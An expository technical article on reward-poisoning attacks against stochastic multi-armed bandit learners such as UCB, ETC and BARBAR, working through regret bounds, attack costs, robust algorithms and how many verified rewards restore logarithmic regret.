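# Recovering logarithmic regret in stochastic bandits when rewards are poisoned

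## The bandit problem, poisoned rewards and verified rewards

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice. In each round, a learner (in practice, a program) picks one of several options and sees the reward for that option only. In the stochastic version, each option has a fixed average reward, unknown to the learner, and individual rewards vary randomly around it. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines that look alike but pay differently. The model arose from the question of how to assign treatments in medical trials, and websites now use bandit algorithms to choose articles and advertisements.

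A good learner's total loss, compared with always choosing the best option, grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds if the rewards are genuine. But an attacker who can alter rewards before they reach the learner can make it choose a bad option almost all the time. One remedy is to let the learner obtain some rewards through a channel the attacker cannot touch, although this takes extra resources. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* that a logarithmic number of these rewards is enough to restore logarithmic loss, whatever the attacker does. Most of the known results on this remedy come from their paper.

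### Arms, gaps and regret

Consider a news site that shows one article to each visitor, an example from the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019). The K articles are the *arms*. A click counts as a reward of 1 and no click as 0, though the theory allows any reward between 0 and 1. The number of visitors, that is, the total number of rounds, is the *horizon* T. Each arm i has a mean reward μ_i (here the probability of a click), and μ* stands for the highest of these means. The *gap* of an arm is its shortfall against the best one:

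Δ_i = μ* − μ_i.

*Regret* is the expected true reward that the learner loses by not choosing the best arm in every round. If i_t is the arm chosen in round t and E denotes an average over all the randomness,

R(T) = T·μ* − E[μ_{i_1} + μ_{i_2} + … + μ_{i_T}].

The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) rewrites this in a form that is easier to work with. Each choice of arm i adds Δ_i to the regret, so regret is the sum over arms of Δ_i times the expected number of times the learner chose arm i. A bound on the expected number of times the learner chooses each suboptimal arm therefore gives a bound on regret.

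The example used throughout has two articles, which visitors click with probabilities 0.5 and 0.7, and a million visitors. So T = 1,000,000, the gap is 0.2, and log T is about 13.8 (log always means the natural logarithm). Showing everyone the worse article would give a regret of 200,000 clicks, the maximum possible. The figures for this example are calculated from the general formulas, not taken from the sources.

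### Two learners without an attacker

The *upper confidence bound* method, UCB, gives every arm a score in every round and picks the arm with the highest score. In the version that Rangi and colleagues use, the score of arm i in round t is

(estimated mean of arm i) + √(8 log t / N_i),

where the estimated mean is the average of the rewards seen from arm i so far and N_i is the number of times the learner has chosen it. The square root is an uncertainty bonus. An arm can come out on top because it has paid well or because the learner has hardly tried it, and either is a decent reason to pick it.

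The proof in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* shows why this keeps regret logarithmic. Whenever UCB picks a worse arm i, at least one of three things must be true: the best arm's score is below its true mean, arm i's average is above its true mean by more than the bonus, or arm i's bonus is still more than half the gap. With a bonus this large, the first two are so rare that they add only a constant to the regret, however long the run. The third stops being true once the learner has tried arm i about 32 log T/Δ_i² times. Each try adds Δ_i to the regret, so the total is at most the sum of 32 log T/Δ_i over the worse arms, plus the constant. This is called regret of order Σ log T/Δ.

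In the running example the bound comes to about 2,200. The actual regret is roughly a quarter of that, and a sharper analysis by Garivier and Cappé, which the survey reports, puts the leading term at 8 log T/Δ. The regret is lower because UCB keeps showing the worse article only until that article's bonus shrinks to the size of the gap, and √(8 × 13.8/N) equals 0.2 at N ≈ 2,760. That makes roughly 2,800 wrong choices in a million and a regret near 550. These figures keep only the leading term. The better article also has a bonus, about 0.01 by the end, which lowers the count towards 2,500. Doubling the horizon to two million visitors would add about 28 to the regret.

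In *explore-then-commit* (ETC), the learner tests the arms until it judges one to be best, then chooses that arm for all remaining rounds. In the simplest version, the designer fixes the number of tests per arm, N, in advance. Too few tests risk committing to the wrong arm, and too many waste rounds. When the gap is unknown, the best compromise in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* is an N of about T^(2/3)·(log T)^(1/3), which gives regret of the same order. For a million visitors, this means 24,000 tests of each article and a regret of about 4,800, nearly nine times that of UCB. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) likewise gives ETC a T^(2/3) rate when the gap is unknown.

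A stopping rule that depends on the data fixes this. The learner alternates between the two arms and, after n tests of each, puts an interval of ±√(2 log T/n) around each average. It stops testing as soon as the intervals no longer overlap and commits to the arm with the higher average. The probability that any interval ever misses its true mean is at most 2/T², so a wrong commitment is extremely unlikely. With a gap of 0.2, the intervals typically stop overlapping when each half-width reaches 0.1, which takes about 2,760 tests per arm. The learner therefore explores for about 5,500 rounds, or half a percent of the run. Half of those rounds go to the worse article, so the regret is again about 550. With more than two arms, the learner drops each arm when its interval falls wholly below another's, and the regret is of order Σ log T/Δ, as for UCB.

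This procedure is a case of *best-arm identification with fixed confidence*, which means sampling until the best arm can be identified with an error probability of at most some chosen δ. For ETC, the natural choice is δ = 1/T. Committing to the wrong arm then has probability at most 1/T and adds at most Δ·T regret, so its contribution to expected regret is at most Δ, here 0.2 of a click.

On clean data, the two methods perform about equally well in this example, but they differ in how long they depend on rewards. UCB never commits to an arm because, as *Fast and Regret Optimal Best Arm Identification* (2023) points out, it re-evaluates its choice in each round using new observations. ETC stops using rewards once it has committed.

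### How many samples it takes to tell two arms apart

No reasonable learner can do better than logarithmic regret for fixed gaps, and the quantity that shows this is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. *A Finite-Time Analysis of Multi-armed Bandits Problems with Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2011) describes it as a measure of how close two distributions are in terms of information. For a bandit it measures how much one sample helps, on average, to tell two reward distributions apart. For rewards of 0 or 1 with means p and q,

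kl(p, q) = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Suppose a visitor who sees the article clicks with probability 0.5. The log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly the outcome favors 0.5 over 0.7. A click is evidence against 0.5, with a ratio of log(0.5/0.7) = −0.34, and no click is evidence for it, with log(0.5/0.3) = +0.51. Both outcomes are equally likely under 0.5, so the average is kl(0.5, 0.7) = 0.087. Log-likelihood ratios add up over independent visitors, so reaching a total of log T = 13.8 takes about 158 visitors on average.

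If the rival mean were 0.51 instead of 0.7, the divergence would drop to 0.0002 and the same weight of evidence would need about 69,000 visitors. The gap has shrunk by a factor of 20 and the sample size has grown by a factor of more than 400, which is where the 1/Δ² in the sample counts comes from. For two identical distributions the divergence is zero, and no amount of sampling separates them. (An attacker who makes all arms look alike exploits exactly this.)

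Lai and Robbins's 1985 lower bound applies to any learner whose number of wrong choices grows more slowly than every positive power of T on every problem with 0-or-1 rewards. As T grows, such a learner must choose each worse arm at least about log T/kl(μ_i, μ*) times. The condition excludes learners that always pick the same arm and are sometimes lucky. In the running example, the formula gives 158 wrong choices and a regret of about 32. UCB's 550 is much higher because its bonus is cautious enough to suit any rewards in [0,1]. UCB's regret still grows at the same rate in T, and a refined method called KL-UCB also comes arbitrarily close to the optimal constant.

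### Bounds for a fixed gap and bounds for every gap

All the logarithmic results so far are *gap-dependent*, meaning that they describe how regret grows with T when the gaps are fixed. When a gap is tiny, the upper bound is still valid but can be too loose to be useful. For Δ = 0.001 and a million visitors, the formula 8 log T/Δ gives a bound of about 110,000 lost clicks, although a learner that always showed the worse article would lose only 1,000.

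A *worst-case* bound has to hold for every possible gap at a given T. Regret is largest at intermediate gaps, because each mistake loses little reward when the gap is very small, and the learner quickly identifies the better arm when it is large. If we take regret to be the smaller of Δ·T and 8 log T/Δ, the most damaging gap in a million rounds is about 0.01, where the two are equal and regret is about 10,500. In general, the worst-case regret of UCB is of order √(K·T·log T), and *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* notes that no learner can guarantee regret of lower order than √(K·T).

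Both bounds hold for UCB, but the worst-case bound grows much faster with the number of visitors. If the site has a hundred million visitors instead of one million, the gap-dependent bound at a gap of 0.2 rises from about 550 to about 740, while the worst-case bound rises from 10,500 to about 121,000. Readers who miss this distinction can easily misread the literature on verified rewards, because Rangi and colleagues state their recovery results in gap-dependent form and their impossibility result for capped verification in worst-case form.

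### What the attacker can do

Now put someone between the site and its learner. In round t the learner chooses arm i_t and the environment produces a true reward r_t between 0 and 1. The attacker adds an alteration ε_t, and the learner observes

r_t + ε_t, where ε_t lies between −r_t and 1 − r_t.

The limits on ε_t keep the observed reward between 0 and 1, so the learner never sees an out-of-range value that would reveal the poisoning. In Rangi and colleagues' model, neither the learner nor the attacker knows the mean rewards beforehand.

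The setting is less contrived than it may sound. Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, had in mind large industrial systems, where one component selects the arm, another collects the reward and a third updates the learner. An attacker can step in where the system joins a reward to the arm that earned it, or where it passes the pair on for the update. They describe an attacker who makes a news site show certain articles to readers of one political leaning, and one who funnels most patients in a clinical trial towards a particular treatment. (Their rewards may be unbounded, so their attacker has more room than one confined to [0,1].)

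Regret still counts true rewards. Suppose the attacker reports a click every time the site shows the worse article. The learner may then record a click from nearly every visitor, while the true click rate is 0.5 and the better article's is 0.7. Over a million visitors the regret approaches 200,000, and it grows in proportion to T. An attack counts as successful when it forces regret of order T. As the next section explains, an attacker can do this to any learner with logarithmic regret by altering only a logarithmic number of rewards.

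There are two ways to measure the attacker's effort. The *number of attacks* is the number of rounds in which ε_t is not zero. The *contamination* C is the sum of the absolute alterations,

C = |ε_1| + |ε_2| + … + |ε_T|.

No alteration changes a reward by more than 1, so contamination never exceeds the number of attacks. Turning 1,000 clicks into non-clicks counts as 1,000 attacks and a contamination of 1,000. Subtracting 0.1 from each of 1,000 rewards counts as the same number of attacks, but the contamination is only 100. Replacing a 0 with a 0 does not count as an attack.

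Attackers also differ in what they know when they alter a reward. A *strong attacker* sees the chosen arm and its reward before deciding on the alteration, while a *weak attacker* must decide before knowing which arm the learner chose. This may limit a weak attacker less than it seems against UCB, because UCB follows a fixed rule, and an attacker who has watched the whole run can work out which arm comes next. If the learner draws its arm at random, a weak attacker can guess wrong, and the algorithms for weak attackers rely on this.

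Finally, a limit on the contamination can hold in every run or only in expectation. If an attacker does nothing in 99 runs out of 100 and contaminates the rewards by a total of 10,000 in the remaining one, the expected contamination is 100, but a limit that holds in every run must be at least 10,000. Results for one type of limit do not automatically carry over to the other, so the type of limit is one of the first things to check when two papers seem to disagree about how much contamination a learner can withstand.

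### Verified rewards and recovery

A *verified reward* is the true reward of the chosen arm, obtained through a channel that the attacker cannot alter. The learner may request one in any round, and it then observes r_t instead of r_t + ε_t. Rangi and colleagues mention two ways to provide verified rewards. One is a secure channel between the environment and the learner, which protects the reward in transit. The other is an audit, which checks a reported reward against a trustworthy record. To audit a reported click, the news site might look it up in server logs that the attacker cannot reach.

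The learner can verify only the reward of the arm it chose. To get a verified reward from the worse article, the site has to show that article to a visitor, which adds 0.2 to expected regret, and it also has to pay for the check. Verifying every round would make the attack irrelevant, since any bandit algorithm would then run as it does on clean data. But secure channels and audits cost money, and a million checks are hard to justify for a choice between two articles. The designer wants to know how few checks are enough and in which rounds to make them.

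The distinction between sure and expected limits also applies to verification. A learner whose *expected* number of verified rewards is of order log T may need far more in an unlucky run. A *verification budget* B is a cap that the learner can never exceed, which is a much harder constraint to satisfy.

In this literature, *recovery* means that the learner's regret is of the same order as it would be without an attack, whatever the attacker does. For methods that may verify as often as they need, this holds even against strong attackers with unlimited contamination who continue until the last round. Regret here means expected regret over the whole run, counted from the first visitor. Recovery does not undo earlier losses. If the site runs unprotected for its first 100,000 visitors and an attacker steers it to the worse article throughout, it loses about 20,000 clicks that later verification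 cannot return.

"The same order" also allows any constant factor. Learners with regrets of 80 log T/Δ and 8 log T/Δ have recovered equally in this sense, though in the running example the first loses about 5,500 clicks and the second about 550.

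## Deciding whether verification is needed

Verified rewards cost money, so a designer should use them only when necessary. They are unnecessary if attacks take a lot of effort, or if some learner can tolerate the likely contamination. Attacks on ordinary learners take very little effort. In the running example, an attacker who deletes about 310 clicks makes the site lose nearly 200,000 clicks. Robust learners tolerate more contamination, but how much more depends on what the attacker can see and how much contamination the designer can rule out beforehand.

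### An attack that reports zeros

In the simplest attack that Rangi and colleagues analyze, the attacker picks a target arm, leaves its rewards alone, and reports 0 whenever the learner chooses any other arm. The attacker needs to know only whether the chosen arm is the target, not the mean rewards, the learner's algorithm, or the reward being overwritten.

Their Proposition 1 shows that this attack works on every learner with logarithmic regret, and the proof uses the learner's own low regret. To the learner, the poisoned rewards are an ordinary bandit problem in which the target arm has its true mean μ_A and every other arm has mean 0. The target is therefore the best arm, and all the others have a gap of μ_A. The learner's regret bound holds for every bandit problem, including this one, so in terms of reported rewards

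μ_A × (expected number of choices of other arms) ≤ constant × (K − 1) × log T/μ_A.

Dividing by μ_A shows that the learner chooses the other arms only (K − 1) log T/μ_A² times, up to a constant. The attacker acts only in those rounds. The learner chooses the target in all the remaining rounds, so if the target is not truly the best arm, the true regret is of order T.

Suppose the target is the worse article, which has a click rate of 0.5, and the attacker reports no click whenever the site shows the better article. UCB gives the better article a score of 0 plus its bonus and the worse one a score of about 0.5, so it returns to the better article only while √(8 × 13.8/N) is above 0.5, which is until N ≈ 440. In 30% of those rounds the visitor would not have clicked anyway, so the attacker changes about 310 rewards. Nearly everyone else sees the worse article, and the regret is about 199,900.

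ETC fails even sooner. With a reported gap of 0.5, its intervals stop overlapping after about 440 tests of each article. It then commits to the worse article, so the attacker can stop after the first 900 visitors.

An attacker can alter fewer rewards by lowering those of the other arms than by raising the target's. An attacker who reports a click every time the site shows the worse article has to invent about 500,000 clicks, because the learner chooses that article more often as the attack succeeds. Jun and colleagues also note that raising the target's rewards requires a total change proportional to T.

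A popular article that suddenly goes 440 showings without a click would look odd to anyone watching the reports. Rangi and colleagues concede that their attack may lower rewards too much, and they give a subtler version that subtracts twice the estimated gap. In the two-article example, this lowers the better article's reported click rate from 0.7 to 0.3, which an attacker can do by deleting four clicks in seven. The reported gap is then only 0.2, so UCB tries the better article about 2,760 times and the attacker deletes about 1,100 clicks. The true figure is somewhat higher because the attacker has to estimate the gap along the way. The subtler attack deletes over three times as many clicks as the original, but that is still a small number.

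Rare rewards offer some protection because the reported gap can never exceed the target's own mean, and UCB takes longer to detect a small gap. If the click rates were 0.05 and 0.07, UCB would try the better article about 30,000 times before the zeros led it to drop that article, and the attacker would have to delete about 2,100 clicks.

### Other learners and other problems

Switching to an algorithm for *adversarial bandits*, a version of the problem in which rewards need not come from fixed distributions, does not help. These algorithms compete with the best arm according to the rewards they observe, which the attacker controls. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can make any no-regret learner, meaning one whose regret grows more slowly than T, choose a target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The total amount by which the attacker changes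 the rewards also grows more slowly than T.

Some problems are harder to poison than others, whichever algorithm the learner uses. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an optimization test for whether an attack that needs little corruption exists in decision problems whose rewards depend linearly on known features, including linear bandits. For example, if one of three articles has features exactly halfway between those of the other two, a learner that assumes linear rewards will always predict its click rate to be the average of theirs. That prediction can never exceed both of the others, so an attacker can't promote the article by lowering them.

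The links between arms provide this protection. In the standard bandit problem, each arm has its own mean, so lowering one arm's reported rewards doesn't affect the estimates for the others. Any target with a positive mean is then vulnerable to the zeroing attack.

### What UCB withstands unaided

When rewards are confined to [0,1], an attacker cannot succeed against UCB with much less than order log T total contamination. Rangi and colleagues base this result on a property they call *conservativeness*. Their Lemma 1 states that by any round t ≥ t₀, UCB has chosen every arm at least log(t/2) times, whatever rewards it has observed. With two arms, t₀ is about 13,000.

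The proof is by contradiction and is easiest to follow with two arms. Suppose that by round t UCB has chosen arm B fewer than log(t/2) times. If we divide the rounds from t/2 to 3t/4 into log(t/2) equal blocks, there are more blocks than choices of B, so in at least one block UCB chose only arm A. Throughout that block, B's bonus is greater than √(8 log(t/2)/log(t/2)) = √8 ≈ 2.8, and so is its score, even if all its rewards were 0. Arm A's average cannot exceed 1, and its bonus falls below 1 once UCB has chosen it a little more than 8 log(3t/4) times. After that, A's score is less than 2 and therefore lower than B's. For t = 1,000,000, this takes about 110 choices, and the block is about 19,000 rounds long. UCB must therefore have chosen B within the block, which contradicts the assumption.

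For a million visitors, the lemma guarantees that UCB shows each article at least 14 times. This bound is loose, because UCB would show an article about 110 times even if nobody clicked on it and everyone who saw the other article clicked on that one.

Theorem 1 uses this to show that UCB's regret grows more slowly than T if the total contamination is at most (log T)^(1−ε) for some ε between 0 and 1. An attacker who contaminates an arm's rewards by a total of c shifts their average over N choices by at most c/N. After an early phase, the lemma guarantees that N is larger than c for every arm. Then c/N is less than 1, so it is smaller than its own square root, which is in turn smaller than √(log t/N). UCB's bonus is √8 times √(log t/N), so it more than covers the attacker's shift, and the usual proof of logarithmic regret applies from that point on. The early phase adds regret of at most order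 T^(1−αε), for any positive constant α with αε ≤ 1/2, provided T is large enough.

The theorem establishes the order of the smallest contamination needed for a successful attack on UCB, but it offers a site very little protection. With ε = 0.3 and α = 1, a million visitors are just enough for it to apply, and the permitted contamination is about 6. Regret stays sublinear if six clicks are deleted, but the proof guarantees nothing for the first 32,000 visitors, on whom the site may lose 6,300 clicks. A limit on expected contamination gives even less protection. A corollary shows that regret is still sublinear, but the bound in its proof includes a term of T/(log T)^(ε/2), which is two-thirds of T in this example.

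### Rewards outside the normal range

These counts assume that the attacker cannot report a reward below 0. Without that limit, a single false report can be enough. In the running example, UCB's bonus for an article it has shown once is √(8 log t), which is about 10.5 at the end of the run. If the attacker reports a reward slightly below −10 the first time the site shows the better article, that article's score stays under 0.5 throughout the run, and UCB never shows it again. The contamination is about 11, compared with 310 for the zeroing attack.

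Jun and colleagues found that an attacker who knows the horizon can control UCB by changing rewards by a total of order √(log T), if rewards are unbounded. The square root comes from UCB's bonus, which is proportional to √(log T) after an arm has been chosen once. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, answered a question they had left open by showing that this is also possible when the attacker does not know the horizon. Each time UCB returns to a non-target arm, Zuo's attacker pushes that arm's average down by a margin that grows by 10% per visit. UCB then returns only about log log T times, and the total change to rewards stays at order √(log T), up to smaller factors. Zuo also proved that no attack can control UCB with a total change of smaller order.

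In one of Jun and colleagues' simulations, with normally distributed rewards and ten million rounds, UCB chose the worse of two arms in all but two rounds under attack. Without the attack it chose that arm 156 times.

Zuo concludes that UCB may be the easiest of the popular algorithms to exploit. Zuo mainly compares it with ε-greedy, which usually picks the arm with the best average but sometimes picks one at random. False reports can't stop the random picks, so an attacker has to keep altering rewards, and the total alteration is of order log T. This ranking depends on rewards being unbounded. When reports must lie between 0 and 1, UCB's conservativeness forces the attacker to alter rewards by a total of order log T as well. Whatever else it decides, a site should therefore reject impossible values before they reach the learner, because this blocks the attack that needs the least alteration,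 at almost no expense.

### Randomizing against a weak attacker

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) introduced BARBAR, an algorithm that picks arms at random so that a weak attacker cannot tell in advance which altered rewards the learner will see.

BARBAR works in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the one before. At the start of an epoch, it uses the previous epoch's gap estimates to plan how often to choose each arm. It plans to choose arm i about λ/(estimated gap)² times, where λ is a constant of order log T when the designer wants a bound on expected regret. In each round it draws an arm at random, with probabilities proportional to the planned numbers. When the epoch ends, it computes new gap estimates from that epoch's rewards alone. It never permanently eliminates an arm, so an arm that looked bad because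 of poisoning gets another chance, and damage from an early epoch fades.

Suppose an epoch has 100,000 rounds and BARBAR plans to choose an article 1,000 times, which gives it a 1% chance of being shown in each round. The article's click rate is 0.7. A strong attacker waits until the article is shown and deletes all of its roughly 700 clicks, which lowers its average to 0. A weak attacker with the same contamination of 700 has to pick 700 rounds in advance. BARBAR shows the article in about seven of them, so the average falls by 0.007. In general, a weak attacker who uses contamination C_m in an epoch of N_m rounds moves an arm's average by about C_m/N_m, however rarely BARBAR chooses that arm.

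Gupta and colleagues prove that BARBAR's expected regret against a weak attacker is at most of order

K·E[C] + Σ log²(KT)/Δ_i.

BARBAR does not need to know C. The second term has a squared logarithm, which is slightly worse than UCB on clean data. The first term grows only in proportion to the contamination, so a weak attacker needs contamination of order T to force regret of order T. Unlike the definition used so far, Gupta and colleagues' measure of contamination counts the largest alteration prepared for any arm in each round, whether or not the learner chooses that arm. A weak attacker's total therefore includes alterations that nobody sees.

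The order of this bound is good, but its large constants make BARBAR better suited to runs much longer than a million rounds. In the published algorithm, λ is 1,024 times a logarithm, or about 20,000 for the two articles when δ, the permitted probability of failure, is 1/T. The first three epochs then take about 842,000 visitors, during which BARBAR shows both articles equally often. By the end of the run it has lost about 94,000 clicks, even without an attack. Choosing at random would lose 100,000, and UCB on clean data loses about 550. Smaller constants would surely work better in practice, but the proof would no longer cover them.

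It has another weakness. The length of an epoch depends on the estimated gaps, so an attacker who distorts the estimates can change how long the next epoch lasts and how often BARBAR chooses bad arms in it. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) removes this problem in a successor called BARBAT, which fixes epoch lengths independently of the observed rewards. (Secure-BARBAR, Rangi and colleagues' variant, adds a capped number of verified rewards instead.)

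### Strong attackers and the order-C barrier

No learner that relies on reported rewards alone can keep its regret below order C in every case. Suppose one of K arms always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. A strong attacker changes the good arm's first C rewards to 0, so the learner sees only zeros until it has chosen that arm C times, and until then it cannot tell which arm is good. Averaged over the possible positions of the good arm, it spends at least (K − 1)C/2 rounds on the others. If it stops choosing some arm before C tries, it may never find the good one.

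This idea underlies the lower bound of order KC that *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states for strong attackers. A weak attacker who tries the same trick has to prepare an alteration of the good arm's reward in every round, so the budget runs out after C rounds. Seeing the choice first therefore gives the attacker an advantage of about a factor of K. With either attacker, once C is of order T, regret is also of order T.

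If the designer knows an upper limit on the contamination C, the learner can add C/N to the half-width of every confidence interval, where N is the number of rewards averaged, and otherwise eliminate arms as usual. This is enough because a contamination of C moves an average of N rewards by at most C/N. Wang and colleagues prove that this method gives regret of order Σ log T/Δ_i + KC, which matches the lower bound up to constants. The result holds for both strong and weak attackers because the learner never relies on randomness.

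For the ETC learner with two articles, the method uses a half-width of √(2 log T/n) + C/n after n tests of each article. The table gives approximate results, calculated from average click rates and ignoring chance variation.

| Contamination allowed for | Regret without an attack | Highest regret if the attacker stays within the allowance | Deleted clicks that defeat the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
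| 0 | 550 | 550 | 310 |
| 100 | 900 | 1,100 | 770 |
| 1,000 | 3,400 | 4,600 | 3,900 |
| 10,000 | 24,000 | 34,000 | 31,000 |

If the learner's corruption allowance is 100, it loses a few hundred extra clicks, but the zeroing attack needs more than twice as much corruption. The loss grows quickly with larger allowances, even if nobody attacks. With an allowance above about 46,000, the intervals still overlap at the end of the run, and the learner alternates between the articles for all million visitors. An attacker who goes far enough beyond the allowance can make the learner commit to the worse article and lose nearly 200,000 clicks. In the table, this takes between three and eight times the allowance.

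This trade-off between clean performance and robustness is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues restate an earlier result that if a learner's regret without an attack is R(T), some attack with contamination of order R(T) can force regret of order T. A learner that does very well on clean data can therefore be attacked with little contamination. Proposition 1 is the case in which R(T) is logarithmic.

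The same result limits what a learner can achieve when C is unknown. Suppose its regret is at most of order T^a + C^b for every C. Without an attack its regret is of order T^a, so contamination of that order can force regret of order T. Therefore (T^a)^b must be at least T, which requires b to be at least 1/a. If the clean regret is of order √T, the dependence on C is at least quadratic. If it is logarithmic, no fixed power of C is enough. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, had already found the same contrast for linear bandits, where the additional regret is linear in a known C and quadratic in an unknown one.

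Wang and colleagues give two kinds of algorithm for unknown C. The first runs in phases of doubling length and halves its contamination allowance with each phase. A late phase may wrongly eliminate the best arm, but only when an almost equally good one remains. This algorithm's regret is of order √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithmic factors. The second kind runs about log₂ T copies of a known-C learner with contamination allowances of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a master algorithm learns which copy to follow. Its regret is of order KC√T or √(KC)·T^(2/3), depending on the master.

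For two articles and a million visitors, if we ignore constants and logarithms, all three expressions reach the worst possible regret of 200,000 at a contamination between 100 and about 320. The zeroing attack on plain UCB uses 310. So for a run of this length, the guarantees for unknown C stop being informative at roughly the contamination an attacker needs to defeat an unprotected learner. They are more useful over longer runs, because the contamination that the first algorithm can tolerate grows like √T, while the contamination needed to attack UCB grows like log T.

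### Robust learners under attack in experiments

Guarantees describe the worst case, and a robust learner might do much better against attacks people actually try. Wang and colleagues tested this over 200,000 rounds with ten arms, whose means ranged from 0.9 down to 0.45 in steps of 0.05. Their attacker used Jun and colleagues' method until its budget of 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000 ran out, and they repeated each setting ten times.

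Among the algorithms that are given C, those with widened intervals kept regret sublinear at every budget, while the earlier methods did badly. So did UCB, which has no protection. Among the algorithms that do not know C, an older layered method designed for weak attackers worked when there was no attack, did poorly at a budget of 6,000 and failed at 9,000. Of these, only the algorithms that choose among copies still had sublinear regret at 9,000, and BARBAR's regret was no longer sublinear.

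This is better than the theory suggests. At C = 9,000, the bounds for unknown C are far above the number of rounds (200,000), so they guarantee nothing. But Jun and colleagues designed their attack for ordinary learners, and an attacker who knew how the master algorithm picks its copy could well do more damage.

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026; experiments from a 2025 preprint) trained each attacker against the specific learner it faced in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*. Each problem had 500 rounds and five arms, with mean rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1 and normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 0.3. The attacker could poison a random 40% of rounds. In those rounds, it added a fixed amount to the reward, learned separately for each arm, with a penalty if the Euclidean norm of the five amounts exceeded a budget of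 3.

Sasnauskas and colleagues compared UCB, *Thompson sampling*, a robust version of each, and two transformers. Thompson sampling draws a plausible mean for each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw. Robust UCB drops the most extreme rewards of each arm before averaging, and robust Thompson sampling adds a term for possible corruption. The transformers are neural networks that the researchers trained on many simulated bandit problems to predict the best arm from past choices and rewards. They also trained one of the transformers against attackers. The table shows average regret over ten repetitions.

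| Learner | No attack | Random attack | Attacker trained against this learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 33.9 | 92.5 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| Robust UCB | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| Transformer | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Transformer trained against attackers | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |

Choosing arms at random would give a regret of about 167 in these problems. Against a trained attacker, the two robust versions barely improve on the originals, even though Sasnauskas and colleagues tuned them and the attacker could not choose which rounds to poison. Random poisoning does much less harm, so you can't learn much from a test with random noise about how a learner will perform under a deliberate attack.

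The transformer trained against attackers is far better, but its robustness depends on the kind of attacker it was trained against. When an attacker adapted to the learner's past choices, the transformer's average regret rose from about 23 to 88. A version trained against adaptive attackers kept regret to 37, but its regret on clean data was higher, at 21. Both versions need simulated problems with known best arms, which a news site with new articles every day may not have. Neither has a guarantee for attacks outside its training.

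### When to pay for verified rewards

The choice depends first on whether the attacker can see which arm the learner chose. Anyone who edits rewards in transit or in stored logs usually can. Click fraud is less obvious, and papers on both weak and strong attackers use it as a motivating example. A bot that loads the page sees the article before it decides whether to click, so the designer should treat it as a strong attacker, though one that controls only its own visits. The weak model fits only if the learner draws its arms at random and the attacker must commit before the draw. When in doubt, it is safer to assume a strong attacker.

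The next step is to set a limit on C, which must be based on information from outside the learner because no one can tell from the reported rewards alone how many are false. A fixed number is much more useful than a percentage. If bots make up at most 1% of traffic, C can be 10,000 in a million visits and 20,000 in two million. The unavoidable loss then grows in proportion to T, and no algorithm that uses only reported rewards can restore logarithmic regret.

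For a run like the one in the example, this leads to the following rule:

- **Strong attacker, no credible limit on C:** use verified rewards. The guarantees without them fail at a few hundred altered clicks.
- **Strong attacker, C certainly below about 100:** widen the confidence intervals and do without verification. The extra regret is a few hundred clicks.
- **Strong attacker, C up to about 1,000:** widened intervals cost roughly 3,000 to 4,000 additional clicks. Verification is the better choice if it costs less than that.
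- **Strong attacker, C in the tens of thousands or proportional to traffic:** use verified rewards.
- **Weak attacker, known limit on C:** widened intervals work here too, with the same costs or lower ones.
- **Weak attacker, unknown C:** a randomized learner such as BARBAR is enough if the run is much longer than a million rounds and a loss of order KC is acceptable. Otherwise, use verified rewards.

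The thresholds depend on the gap, the number of arms and the horizon, so a designer with a different problem should recalculate them. Setting the allowance too high wastes thousands of clicks, but setting it several times too low can lose almost everything the learner was supposed to gain.

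## How many verified rewards are necessary

A learner that must recover from every attack needs a number of verified rewards that grows like log T, and some of them must come from the best arm. In the two-article example, the formula for very long runs gives about 330 verified rewards per article, or 660 in total. A million visitors is too short a run to rely on that formula, so fewer verified rewards may be enough. The simplest proof shows only that at least about 60 are needed.

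### An attacker who erases every click

Rangi and colleagues establish the need for verification in their Theorem 2. Take any α between 0 and 1 and any β above 1. For every learner that they call consistent, there is a time t* and an attack with the following property. Suppose T is at least 2t* and satisfies

(log T)^(1−α) + β log(4 log T) ≤ log T.

If the learner then makes fewer than

(log T)^(1−α) / min KL(i₁, i₂)

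verifications in T rounds, its expected regret is at least of order (log T)^β. Here KL(i₁, i₂) is the KL divergence between the reward distributions of two arms, and the minimum runs over pairs of arms. Because β is above 1, this regret is of higher order than log T, so the learner has not recovered. The theorem assumes that the number of verifications stays below the threshold in every run. Corollary 2 makes the same claim when only the expected number does.

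In the proof, the attacker reports 0 in every round that the learner does not verify. All arms then look the same in those rounds, so only verified rewards carry information. The attacker does not need to see which arm the learner chose, so a weak attacker can do this too. The site would soon notice that nobody clicks, but that wouldn't help it work out which article is better. An attacker who wants to stay hidden could report clicks at random at a fixed rate, and the learner would learn just as little.

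This attack requires a lot of contamination. If the site mostly shows the better article, the attacker deletes about 700,000 clicks in a million visits. The theorem therefore concerns learners that must withstand unlimited contamination. A site with a small, credible limit on C can still use the widened confidence intervals from the previous section.

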